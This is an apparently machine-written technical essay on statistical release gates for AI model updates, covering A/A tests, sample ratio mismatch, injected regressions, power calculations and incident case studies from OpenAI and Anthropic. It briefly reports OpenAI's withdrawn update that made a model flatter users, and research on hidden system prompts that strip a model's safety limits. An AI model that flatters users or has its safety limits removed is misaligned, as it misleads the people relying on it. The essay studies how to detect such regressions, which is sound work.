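An A/A test can fail even when every formula is right, because the two copies of the model were treated differently. One copy may run on slower servers, or its logs may lose more users. As with run shifts, adding questions makes the false rejections more frequent. Suppose the invented lab's release system gives new deployments a lower limit on answer length, which cuts off enough answers to reduce the benchmark score by one point. The check then rejects this copy of the incumbent roughly a quarter of the time with 6,000 questions, and more than 90% of the time with 24,000.

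Companies that run experiments on websites, especially Microsoft, have published the most detailed accounts of these faults. In many of the cases they describe, the two versions differed, but the metric moved for a reason unrelated to quality. The same faults would make two identical versions look different.

### Redirects and lost logs

Some website experiments redirect one group of users to a new address but not the other. The redirected users wait longer for their page, and some never arrive. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010), in *Online Experiments*, describe a Microsoft test that sent each group to a different website. One of the sites redirected visitors from outside the United States to an international site that kept its logs in another system, so those visitors were missing from the data. Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn in their chapter on A/A tests that redirecting only one group usually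 makes an A/A test fail. Redirecting both groups or neither fixes the problem.

Logs can also lose single events. A team at Bing added code that ran whenever someone clicked a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, yet users seemed to click more. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) traced the increase to how browsers report clicks. The browser sends the server a small request for each click. Chrome, Firefox and Safari often cancelled these requests when the user left the page, and Safari sometimes lost more than half of them. The new code kept users on the page a little longer, so more reports got through. Internet Explorer didn't cancel the requests, so engineers could recognise the fault when clicks rose only in the other browsers.

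*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem with Skype on iPhones. A new way of delivering notifications appeared to change the share of calls that connected, although there was no reason it should. The app stored its logs until the phone was on wifi and discarded the oldest when the storage filled up. The new notifications kept the app awake a few seconds longer, which gave it time to send more logs. This made metrics based on the phones' logs invalid, but those based on the server's logs were still sound. The paper recommends using server logs where possible and measuring the loss rate of every event that comes from a user's device. Engineers can measure this by comparing the device's count with the server's, or by numbering the events and looking for gaps.

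Even when no logs are missing, the two sides can count different kinds of events. When Microsoft's MSN.com began opening links in a new tab, the home page's average loading time rose by 8.32%. Users no longer pressed the back button to return to the home page, so the average lost the fast reloads of a page already stored by the browser. A 7.8% drop in the number of home page loads revealed the cause. A gate that tracks a ratio, such as flagged replies per message, should therefore report the numerator and denominator as well.

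### Counting the users on each side

The simplest test for missing or misdirected users is to count them. If the lab assigns half of its canary users to each version, the logs should show about half on each side. When the counts differ by more than chance allows, engineers call it a sample ratio mismatch. They detect it with a chi-squared test, which compares the observed count O with the expected count E in each group:

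χ² = (O₁ − E₁)²/E₁ + (O₂ − E₂)²/E₂.

Ron Kohavi gives a real example in a talk published by VWO, a company that sells software for A/B tests. One group had about 820,000 users and the other about 815,000. With an equal split, each should have had 817,500, so

χ² = 2,500²/817,500 + 2,500²/817,500 = 15.3,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00009. The larger group has only 50.15% of the users, but so small an imbalance is very unlikely with so many people. If the groups had 820 and 815 users instead, the p-value would be 0.90. The test works for unequal splits too, such as 5% and 95%, as long as the expected counts match the plan.

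Engineers set a strict threshold because they run this test on every experiment. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* gives the company's threshold as 0.0005, and its platform doesn't show an experiment's results until the counts pass. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) suggests hiding the results when the p-value is below about 0.001.

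Mismatches are common. Microsoft found one in about 6% of its experiments, and LinkedIn used to have them in about 10% of its "triggered" experiments, which analyse only users who reach the feature under test. Chance alone would produce a p-value below 0.0005 in 0.05% of experiments, so nearly all of Microsoft's mismatches were probably real faults. At a rate of 6%, the lab's 50 canaries would have three mismatches a year. If each one led to an automatic rollback, the lab would have three false rollbacks against an allowance of one. The lab's rate may well be lower, because many of the known causes involve browsers and phone apps, and a model's servers can keep their own logs.

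Users missing from the logs are seldom typical. When an MSN experiment increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, engagement appeared to fall because a filter had misclassified some of the most active users as bots and removed them. Once engineers fixed the filter, the result became a gain. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the makers of a retired browser extension that checked for mismatches, describes a website test with 9,463 users on the old page and 7,681 on the new one. The new page took about five seconds longer to load, which disrupted the tracking. Among the users in the logs, 2.48% bought something on the old page and 2.51% on the new one. If the 1,782 missing users all left without buying, the new page's true rate was 2.04%.

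A harmful mismatch can go undetected in a small canary. Suppose the incumbent's logs lose 3% of its 10,000 users, and the lost users flag 10% of their replies instead of the usual 5%. The incumbent's measured flag rate falls to about 4.85%, so an identical candidate looks 0.15 points worse. A check designed to reject an identical model 0.1% of the time would then reject it about 1.2% of the time. At Microsoft's threshold, the chi-squared test would detect the missing users in only about 9% of such canaries.

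A mismatch in group sizes can be almost harmless. *Taxonomy Of Causes* describes an assignment service that divided users into 1,000 buckets and gave the control group one too few, so that a 50/50 split became 49.9/50. According to the page, A/A tests should expose this quickly, but a p-value of 0.0005 would take about 12 million users. The buckets were random, so the error slightly reduced statistical power but caused no bias. Faults that move a particular kind of user into one group are worse. In one Bing experiment, a misconfiguration put all of Microsoft's internal traffic in the control group. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker say the analysis must exclude users whom the system can't assign at random.

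A gate that reads the counts every hour needs a test that allows for repeated looks, as the canary's other checks do. *Running HighQuality Experiments at Scale* (2022) describes a large platform that has used a sequential probability ratio test for this since early 2019.

A mismatch in an A/A test always points to a fault in the comparison, but in a real canary the candidate may be the cause. *Taxonomy Of Causes* mentions a new feature that crashed an app on an older operating system. The crashes destroyed the logs, and engineers found the bug because users were missing from the data. A gate that discards every mismatched canary and tries again could overlook such a failure. When a mismatch occurs, the gate should instead stop the canary and alert an engineer, without recording either a pass or a regression.

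### Caches and newly started servers

A small group can look slower just because it is small. In a Microsoft experiment described by Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker, a version with a minor change to how a page generated its results scored worse on many metrics. Both versions stored recent results in one shared cache, but under different keys, so neither could use the other's entries. The control group had far more traffic and filled most of the cache, so the new version found its results there less often and had to generate them again. The engineers added a "dummy" control group with the same share of traffic as the new version, which gave the two groups equal use of the cache.

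This repair makes the comparison somewhat less precise. If the candidate gets 5% of traffic, comparing it with another 5% instead of the remaining 95% raises the standard error by about 38%.

Server age also matters. A server that has run for weeks has full caches but may have accumulated problems such as leaked memory, while a newly started one has neither. A gate that compares a new candidate with the existing production servers may therefore measure the effects of the restart instead of the model. The set-up Netflix recommends for Kayenta avoids this by starting two new, equally sized groups of servers, one running the candidate and the other, called the baseline, running the version in service. Kayenta compares those two groups, and the rest of production runs as before.

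A new baseline removes the bias from start-up but can add noise. With the candidate on four servers and the incumbent on hundreds, the lab's user-level test rejected an identical model about 0.8% of the time. If the incumbent also runs on four new servers, the rate rises to about 2%, because both groups depend on a few machines. The lab should therefore use more servers in each group.

Matching the two sides also hides any fault that they share. *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a test at Microsoft News in which a configuration error removed the search box from both versions. Users were much less satisfied, but comparing the two versions did not reveal the drop. Microsoft found the error only by comparing the experiment with ordinary production users, who received none of the experiment's code. The lab can do the same by comparing the baseline with production. A gap that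 fades after the first hours suggests cold caches, while a lasting one suggests that the release system starts the incumbent with the wrong settings.

### Different machines and settings

Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker warn that running the old version on the existing machines and the new one on another set can severely bias the result if the two sets differ in hardware, network, software patches or data centre. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe how Facebook engineers who planned to test a new version of a service on a new fleet first ran an A/A test between the old and new fleets. The test failed, although the engineers believed the hardware was identical. The fix is to run both versions on the same machines, as Bakshy and Frachtenberg did in Perflab by swapping the versions between servers.

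Versions that start out identical can become different during a test. For example, an engineer may fix a bug in the control version but not in the other. In one experiment, Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker found that a new version performed 2% better than the old one. A graph of hourly results showed that the gap had widened during a single seven-hour period, when an editorial error had made the two websites differ. The gap disappeared when they excluded those seven hours.

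The lab can prevent most of this by freezing the settings on both sides throughout the canary. If it has to make an urgent repair, it should apply the repair to both sides at the same time and record the time.

### Users carried over from an earlier test

Bing once ran an experiment in which metrics unrelated to the change moved by highly significant amounts. When the engineers repeated it with more users, many of the effects disappeared. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues traced the problem to earlier experiments. Bing sorted its users into fixed buckets and kept reusing those buckets, so a group that had just had a bad experience could become one side of the next test.

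To find out how long such effects last, the engineers ran a seven-day A/A test on two groups, then a 47-day experiment, and then watched the same groups after the experiment ended. The groups took about three weeks to become alike again. In another case, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and the affected group hadn't fully recovered after three months. The invented lab releases about one update a week, so a three-week effect would last through about three later canaries and a three-month effect through about a dozen.

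Bing dealt with lingering effects from earlier experiments by randomly reassigning users for each new experiment, using a new hash seed. Anyone still affected by an earlier experiment then has the same chance of being put in either group. Each experiment needs its own control group, because one shared by several experiments wouldn't have the same mix of users from earlier experiments as each treatment group.

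A lab that retries a rejected canary should also draw new user groups. If the first attempt annoyed its users, keeping them in the candidate group would count the same harm twice.

### Groups that differed before the canary

Even a correct random split can put more demanding users on one side. Microsoft tested a new storage format for some data in its Edge browser, a change users shouldn't have noticed. A key measure of engagement fell, with a p-value of 0.01, and nothing in the other metrics explained why. The drop could have been a false positive, but repeating the experiment would have taken time.

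To investigate such cases, Microsoft's engineers run a retrospective A/A test, which calculates the same metric for the same two groups in the period before the experiment. The new version can't have caused a gap that already existed. Microsoft calls the test a useful indicator but not conclusive proof, and the article doesn't report the result for Edge.

The gate's threshold accounts for unlucky splits only on average. Suppose the candidate's group was two standard errors worse than the incumbent's in the week before the canary, and the gaps in the two periods have a correlation of 0.7. The group would then be, on average, 1.4 standard errors worse during the canary even with no change to the model. With this split, a check designed to reject an identical model 0.1% of the time does so about 0.9% of the time. A lab that uses the same split for every release could reject several harmless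 updates in a row.

One remedy is to choose a better split in advance. Microsoft's Seedfinder tries a couple of hundred seeds on past data and picks the one that gives the fewest significant differences. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues describe a simpler rule, which is to draw a new split if the retrospective A/A test gives a p-value below 0.2 on any key metric. With ten independent metrics, about one split in nine would pass. Groups balanced in this way differ less than the usual standard error assumes, so an unadjusted check will reject identical models less often than its threshold allows and miss some regressions that an adjusted check could catch.

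The lab can instead correct for the imbalance when it calculates the result. If D is the gap during the canary and D₀ the gap beforehand, the check uses

adjusted gap = D − θD₀,

where θ is the amount by which D usually changes when D₀ changes by one. With a correlation of ρ between the two gaps, this multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ²). For the lab's correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls by 29%, so the check also gains power. New users have no earlier data, so the correction helps less on a service that is growing quickly.

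The lab should apply the correction to every canary. If engineers look at the earlier data only after a rejection, they will sometimes explain away a real regression, and they will miss the regressions that a lucky split hid. The offline benchmark doesn't have this problem because both versions answer the same questions.

### The same faults in model serving

The table gives each fault's counterpart in model serving. "Documented" means that someone has measured the effect on a model's results, not that the difference has spoiled a published A/A test. The inferred counterparts are based on the web cases and on how model servers work.

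| Fault in web experiments | Counterpart in model serving | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect on one side | The router sends one version's requests through an extra step or to a more distant data centre | Inferred |
| Unequal logging | Timeouts remove one version's longest answers from the metrics | Inferred |
| Unequal or empty caches | A new server has no stored work from earlier prompts, so its first replies are slower | Inferred |
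| Different hardware | One version runs on an older type of chip | Documented: 2.7% of scores flipped, with no detectable drop (Kübler and colleagues) |
| Different software | One version runs on another serving program | Documented: gaps of up to 16.6 points (Pape and colleagues) |
| Different settings | One version has an extra line in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every request | Documented: a 3% drop on one evaluation (Anthropic) |
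| Different settings | One version has a lower limit on the number of tokens it can handle | Documented: a 7-point drop (Kübler and colleagues) |
| Carry-over | A conversation still contains replies from an earlier candidate | Inferred |
| Imbalance before the test | One side has more users who habitually flag replies | Inferred |

Of the inferred faults, the cache problem seems especially likely. Many requests to a chatbot begin with the same system prompt, and serving software can store its work on that text and reuse it. A new server caches the shared system prompt after a few requests, but if the router moves a user there halfway through a conversation, the server has to process the whole history again. In the first hours, the candidate could therefore be slower for the users with the longest conversations. A new baseline would be slow for the same reason, so the comparison would be fair.

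Carry-over may also be stronger in a chatbot than in a search engine, because the previous model's replies are part of the new model's input, and the new model may imitate their style or repeat their mistakes. The lab could measure the canary's quality from the first conversation each user begins after the switch to the canary onward.

A difference in settings makes the rejection false only if the difference is confined to the test. If the release system would also apply the lower token limit in full service, users would get the shortened answers, and the gate is right to block the release even though the weights haven't changed.

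### Diagnosing a failed A/A test

*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* draws on experiments with more than 25 products at four companies and gives ten rules of thumb for finding the cause of a mismatch. *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the rules. Many of these rules also help when the counts are correct but the metrics disagree. The lab could sensibly start with the checks that are quick and can invalidate everything else.

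1. **Count both sides.** Compare the numbers of users, messages and benchmark answers with the plan. If users are missing, find out why before interpreting any other metric.
2. **Confirm that the copies are identical.** Compare the weights, system prompt, temperature, token limits, serving software, chip type and start time. Include the logging code, because extra logging on one side can recover users that the other side loses.
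3. **Plot the gap over time.** A gap that is largest at the start suggests cold caches or a late start on one side. A sudden jump suggests an incident or a change of settings.
4. **Divide the data into segments.** Look at each server, app version, country and type of question. One segment in 20 will fall below a 5% threshold by chance, so only a very small p-value is a useful clue.
5. **Follow the records.** Compare the counts in the servers' raw logs with the counts after each stage of processing. The first stage at which the two sides diverge probably contains the fault.
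6. **Check the users' history.** Calculate the same metrics for the same groups before the test, and find out whether either group took part in a recent canary.
7. **Swap the sides.** Keep the groups of users as they are and exchange their servers. If the gap moves with the servers, suspect the machines. If it stays with the users, suspect carry-over or an unlucky split.
8. **Examine the statistics.** If both sides had the same treatment, look for a standard error that is too small, repeated looks at the data, outliers or rare events.

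The lab may find no fault behind a rejection. A gate that exactly meets its 2% limit on false rejections still rejects at least one of 30 independent A/A runs about 45% of the time. An unexplained rejection therefore stays in the count, and engineers shouldn't change the gate just to make it go away. If they find a fault and repair it, the lab has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different gate.

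## Checking that the gate still catches real regressions

A gate that never rejects anything passes every A/A test, so engineers who keep tightening rejection thresholds and widening standard errors to stop false rejections may not notice that the gate now lets almost everything through. Engineers can check for this with injected regressions. They damage a model by a known amount, submit it as an ordinary candidate, and record how often the gate rejects it.

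### Damaging a model on purpose

| Injected regression | How to vary its size | What it resembles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier quantization (fewer bits for each of the model's numbers) | Use 8, 4 or 3 bits | A cheaper way of serving the model | The lab has to measure the true drop |
| Older checkpoint (a copy saved earlier in training) | Go further back | A training run that went wrong | It may be better at some tasks |
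| Corrupted answers | Replace 1%, 2% or 4% of answers with wrong ones | Scattered serving errors | Real damage is seldom spread so evenly |
| Harmful system prompt | Add it to a larger share of requests | A bad edit to the instructions | It tests only the behaviour it targets |

Corrupted answers are the easiest to start with because the lab knows the size of the drop. If the model gets half of its questions right, replacing a random 2% of its answers with wrong ones lowers the score by one point, since half of those answers were already wrong. The lab can repeat this thousands of times on stored answers without running a model. For the other three kinds, it has to measure the true drop separately, using many more answers than the gate does. The number of bits alone is a poor guide to the size of the drop. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, one 8-bit format did no detectable harm to a model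 that lost 1.7 points with 4-bit weights.

The choice of model to corrupt also matters. If the lab corrupts a copy of the incumbent that would otherwise flip only 1.3% of its answers, the 6,000-question check catches a one-point drop 98% of the time at the lab's 0.1% threshold. The check catches a real candidate that is one point worse and flips 10% of its answers only 26% of the time, because the extra flips add noise. The lab should therefore corrupt a harmless candidate that differs from the incumbent, such as a past update that turned out well.

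The damaged model should go through the whole gate, including its stopping rule and retry policy, because a regression may show up in several checks. If three independent checks each have a 26% chance of catching it, the gate catches it 59% of the time.

Some kinds of damage are much harder to detect than others, as research on secret changes to rented models shows. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of the methods tested could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, but the best one reliably caught hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safety limits. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) could detect some quantized models from about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, but its best test was much worse at detecting a 16-bit version. *You've Changed* (2025) mixed the output of two older OpenAI models and could consistently detect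 a three-point change in the mix from the number of words alone. These methods test for any difference, so a gate that used them would also reject improvements.

### The curve the lab should expect

The results are easiest to read as a graph, with the true drop along the bottom and the rejection rate up the side. The lab can calculate the expected curve for a paired check beforehand. With N questions and a flip rate of f, the standard error of the score difference is √(f/N). The check blocks when the measured drop exceeds z_α standard errors, where z_α is 1.645 for a 5% threshold and 3.090 for a 0.1% threshold. If the true drop is δ, the measured drop varies around δ with almost the same standard error, so

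power = Φ(δ√(N/f) − z_α),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The table applies this formula to the lab's 6,000 questions with a flip rate of 10%. The last column adds the half-point shifts between runs from the earlier example and assumes the lab has raised its cut-off to allow for them.

| True drop (points) | 5% threshold | 0.1% threshold | 0.1% threshold, with run shifts |
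|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 72% | 11% |
| 2 | over 99% | 97% | 26% |
| 3 | over 99% | over 99% | 72% |

The measured curve should start at the false-rejection rate from the A/A tests and climb to nearly 100%. It crosses 50% where the true drop equals the check's cut-off, which is 1.3 points for the lab at a 0.1% threshold. If it crosses there but climbs more slowly than expected, the comparison has noise that the formula leaves out, such as run shifts. If it stays near zero even for very large drops, the damage isn't reaching the answers that the check scores, perhaps because the software is reusing stored ones.

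A few runs at each size give only a rough estimate of the gate's power. If the gate rejects 16 of 20 damaged models, the 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. Fitting one curve to the results at all sizes makes better use of the runs than treating each size separately.

### An agent gate that catches only large faults

*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* reports this kind of experiment on the agent gate that its developers had repaired after A/A tests. They divided the agent's users into two halves and altered the logs of one half by blanking out answers, repeating users' requests, inserting unwanted text, or lengthening response times. They ran each fault 300 times at each strength. The table gives the increase that the gate caught 80% of the time.

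| Metric | Normal level | Increase caught 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failed answers | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Failed long reports | 8.0% | 9.7 points |
| Response time in normal mode | 40 seconds | 46% |
| Users repeating a request | 13.6% | 18.1 points |
| Users repeating a request after a failure | 51.5% | 35.5 points |
| Answers that name the operating company unasked | 1.6% | 2.1 points |
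| File-summary template used with no file | 1.1% | 1.5 points |

Failed answers would have to almost double before the gate could reliably catch the increase. The check on repeated requests is weaker still, since their rate would have to rise from 13.6% to about 32%. A team could reasonably keep that metric for diagnosis but shouldn't count on it to stop a bad release.

The developers also looked at which checks fired. Faults in users' conversations or in the agent's compliance with its instructions set off unrelated checks at most 2% of the time. Injected failures were an exception because they changed the number of cases behind the "after a failure" metric, which then raised an alarm in about 16% of runs.

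The experiment assigned each fault to users at random, while a real fault may affect a single feature and the people who use it most. It also left out answer quality, because measuring that required a separate audit of sampled conversations, so it is unknown whether the gate can catch an agent that responds promptly but gives worse answers. Balachandran's audit flagged injected regressions after a median of 964 inputs, but on simpler classification tasks with far more data.

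### How many questions a check needs

Rearranging the power formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a drop of δ:

N = (z_α + z_β)² × f / δ²,

where z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. To detect a one-point drop with 10% flips, a check with a 5% threshold needs

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 6,200 questions.

At a 0.1% threshold, the first number in the bracket becomes 3.090 and the answer rises to about 15,500.

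| Drop to detect | Flip rate | Questions at a 5% threshold | Questions at a 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10% | 1,500 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 10% | 6,200 | 15,500 |
| 0.5 points | 10% | 24,700 | 61,800 |
| 1 point | 4% | 2,500 | 6,200 |
| 1 point | 25% | 15,500 | 38,600 |

The lab's stricter threshold therefore requires 2.5 times as many questions, and halving the drop it wants to detect takes four times as many. With 6,000 questions, the smallest drop it can catch 80% of the time is about 1.6 points. Asking every question three times would lower that to about one point, provided the flips come from randomness in the answers and not from lasting differences between the versions.

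The lab could also loosen the threshold on the most important of its 20 checks. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% would increase that check's chance of catching a one-point drop from 26% to 55%. The gate's maximum false rejection rate would rise from 2% to 2.9% per release, or about one extra false rollback every two years. That seems worthwhile for a check on a core skill.

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) tested a formula of this kind on real benchmark results. Kotawala's version tests for differences in either direction, so it needs about 7,800 questions, compared with 6,200 for the lab's one-sided check. For three pairs of models, Kotawala repeatedly drew samples of the recommended size, and the test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of them, against a target of 80%.

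Three common power calculators are designed to compare two separate groups. Kotawala shows that if an engineer adjusts their output for pairing in the obvious way, the result is about half the number of questions required. A lab that made this mistake with a 0.1% significance threshold would have about 38% power instead of 80%.

The number of questions needed rises further when the questions are related. The MMLU-Pro benchmark has 12,032 questions across 14 subjects. For one pair of models, Kotawala's estimate of the number needed rose from 432 to 13,621 when the questions were grouped by subject, because the gap between the models came mainly from certain subjects. The estimate is rough because there are only 14 subjects, but real updates can easily harm some subjects more than others.

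### Dropping questions that never flip

Kübler and colleagues show that removing questions that don't flip doesn't change the paired test's power, but nobody knows in advance which questions a new candidate will flip.

A shortened version of MMLU-Pro, based on repeated runs of one model, has a little over half the questions and keeps 86% to 89% of the flips caused by compression. If the lost flips include gains and losses in the same proportion as the rest, the measured drop, in standard errors, is 93% to 94% as large as on the full benchmark. Removing the same number of questions at random would have reduced it to about 75%. A lab that needs 15,500 ordinary questions could get the same statistical power from roughly 10,000 chosen this way.

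A shortened benchmark reliably catches regressions only if they affect the kinds of questions whose results varied in the past. Suppose a candidate can no longer handle dates and fails 240 questions that the incumbent always answers correctly. The full benchmark would show a two-point drop, but if the lab had discarded all 240 questions, the shortened one would show no drop.

The lab can guard against this with little extra computation by running a random tenth of the discarded questions as a separate check. About 24 of the 240 failures should appear in that sample. The incumbent almost never misses these questions, so ten losses with no gains are enough to block a release at the 0.1% threshold, and the check would catch this fault more than 99% of the time. The sample should come from questions the incumbent always gets right, because those it always gets wrong can't reveal a decline, although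 some of them will become useful when the model improves.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Checks at several AI companies have passed changes that made a product worse. A check can fail because it has too little statistical power or measures the wrong thing, and people can overrule a warning.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 was mainly a failure of measurement. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The small user test before launch also used these ratings, along with users' preferences and usage. If people tend to reward flattery, the same bias affected both the training and the test, and testing more users would have made the result more precise without removing the bias.

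OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery, and its written principles for the model discourage it. Its expert testers still didn't flag flattery itself, partly because some were more concerned about tone and style. Their doubts were the only warning that correctly suggested a problem, but people overruled them. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

The company first tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, the night before the rollback. It then added evaluations for flattery and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good.

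### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse, though the model's weights were sound. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the company's account.

- **Misrouted requests:** from August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests until a routine change on August 29 sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share was 16%.
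- **Corrupted output:** from August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and some code contained obvious errors.
- **A compiler fault:** a change in late August exposed a hidden bug in the software that translates the model's code for Google's chips. The system sometimes dropped the most probable token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

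According to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The drop in the average score may also have been too small to detect. If misrouted requests scored ten points lower, the average would have fallen by only 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests were affected. By the power formula, a check like the lab's would need about 2.4 million questions to detect that drop. When 16% of requests were affected, the average would have fallen by 1.6 points, and 6,000 questions would be enough.

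Even a huge benchmark would have missed the routing bug if its questions didn't pass through the production router. In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on its production systems. The average also hid how unevenly the bug affected users. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a string of bad answers while most had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, but Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (September 2025), described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests only as a small percentage.

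More direct tests could have caught two of the bugs without a large sample. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, and this test is far more sensitive to that fault than an accuracy score. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests and the company's reliance on more evaluations. Unit tests check one piece of code against a known correct result. Hearn has a point about the compiler fault, since a test can verify that the most probable token is still available. But the bug came and went with the surrounding conditions, so such a test would have to run on the production configuration.

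### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's account of Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 describes two changes besides the line that shortened answers. The company's checks missed each of the three for a different reason.

On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests had detected slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the gain in speed worth the decline. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on April 7. No threshold could have settled whether to make the change, because that depended on how much quality users would give up for speed.

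On March 26, engineers tried to save computation by deleting Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by the company's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display experiment hid it in most command-line sessions. The tests had to include a long pause to catch it, so adding more ordinary test conversations wouldn't have helped.

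The line that shortened answers is harder to classify. It told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The original evaluations may have missed the 3% drop because they lacked the right tasks or because they were too small. If the drop was three percentage points and 22% of tasks changed outcome between runs, as in the coding-agent example above, one run of a 500-task benchmark would catch it only 42% of the time even at a 5% threshold. Anthropic doesn't give the sizes of its evaluations, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

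During the investigation, the company tested an automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the deletion bug. Given all the relevant code, a reviewer based on the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug, while one based on Opus 4.6 didn't. Any lab can reuse its past failures like this. The invented lab could keep three as test cases: a system prompt that makes the model flatter users, a router that misdirects 1% of requests, and a conversation that loses its history. It could then run each through the gate whenever the gate changes.

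### Rare and severe harms

Average scores are almost useless for detecting rare harms. Suppose the incumbent gives dangerous instructions in 1 of 10,000 answers and the candidate does so in 1 of 1,000. This tenfold increase lowers the average score by 0.09 points. The lab's 6,000-question check would block the candidate about 0.2% of the time, barely more often than it would block an identical model.

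Counting the dangerous answers separately helps, but the paired test still needs too many of them. With 6,000 prompts, the candidate would give about six. The test requires at least ten at the 0.1% threshold, so it would catch this candidate only about 5% of the time. Small test suites have the same problem at looser thresholds. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compares AI agents on 60 tasks per benchmark. At that size, an exact two-sided test at 5% needs six flips, all in the same direction. A change that altered 5% of the tasks would go undetected 92% of the time, and detecting it with 80% power would take 157 tasks.

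The lab can give the paired test more power by choosing prompts likely to provoke the harm. If the candidate fails on 5% of these prompts and the incumbent never does, 300 prompts are enough for more than 90% power. But the lab can't infer from the result how often ordinary users would encounter the harm, and the prompts cover only harms that someone has thought of.

A test that finds no rare harms may also have missed them. If a candidate gives no dangerous answers to 6,000 prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of dangerous answers is still about one in 2,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts with no dangerous answers.

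### Zero tolerance or a statistical threshold

Some developers don't want a significance test for severe harms at all. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* allows no violations of certain fixed requirements, while other metrics fail only if the decline is statistically significant. The argument for zero tolerance is that an ordinary test passes a candidate unless there is strong evidence of harm, which is the wrong default when one bad answer could do serious damage. In the example above, blocking on any dangerous answer would catch the worse candidate 99.8% of the time.

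The same rule would reject an identical model 45% of the time, because the incumbent also occasionally gives a dangerous answer. To keep that check within its 0.1% share of the budget, the incumbent's true rate would have to be below about one in six million. Zero tolerance therefore works for things a sound system essentially never does, such as showing one customer another customer's files. The number of prompts still determines how strict the rule is. With 600 prompts instead of 6,000, the rule would catch the worse candidate only 45% of the time.

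Grading errors make the problem worse. In the same study, 87% of the matches for a Chinese word meaning "human" came from the Chinese term for artificial intelligence, which contains that word. When two AI judges looked for exaggerated claims, one flagged 53 sessions and the other 15. A zero-tolerance gate that relied on either method would have repeatedly blocked releases for faults that may not have existed.

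If the lab knows the incumbent's normal rate, it can set a limit between these extremes. With 6,000 prompts and a normal rate of one dangerous answer in 10,000, rolling back at five or more dangerous answers rejects an identical model about 0.04% of the time and catches the tenfold increase 71% of the time. The lab could also hold the release for human review whenever there is even one dangerous answer. At the normal rate, it would need about 23 reviews a year, many of which should be quick because the reviewer only has to read a few answers.

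OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals raises a similar problem. Its testers were right to doubt the flattering update, but one case doesn't show how often such doubts are justified. A lab can find out by sometimes giving its testers two copies of the same model under different names, and sometimes a model with a known fault. This would measure how often they object when nothing has changed (the false-rejection rate) and how often they catch a real fault (the power).

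## Giving the gate authority and keeping it calibrated

A lab can give its gate authority in steps. At first the gate only records its decisions, then it alerts an engineer, then it blocks releases, and finally it rolls them back automatically. Each step makes a false rejection more disruptive. It also makes a missed regression more likely to reach users, because engineers stop checking releases themselves once they trust the gate.

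### Four levels of authority

The table lists the evidence the invented lab requires at each level. The figures are the lab's choices, not an industry standard. A complete run is an A/A test that goes through both the offline stage and the canary.

| Level | What the gate does | Evidence on false rejections | Evidence on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Logs its verdict while engineers decide as before | None yet | None yet |
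| Alert | Notifies an engineer when a check fails | 30 complete runs without a rejection (rate below about 9.5%) | Catches nearly every severe injected fault, such as a five-point drop |
| Block | Holds the release until an engineer clears it | The same runs, plus a simulation that gives 2% or less | Catches an injected two-point drop about 80% of the time |
| Roll back alone | Withdraws the candidate without asking | 181 complete runs with at most four rejections (rate below 5%) | The same two-point test, repeated on the current incumbent |

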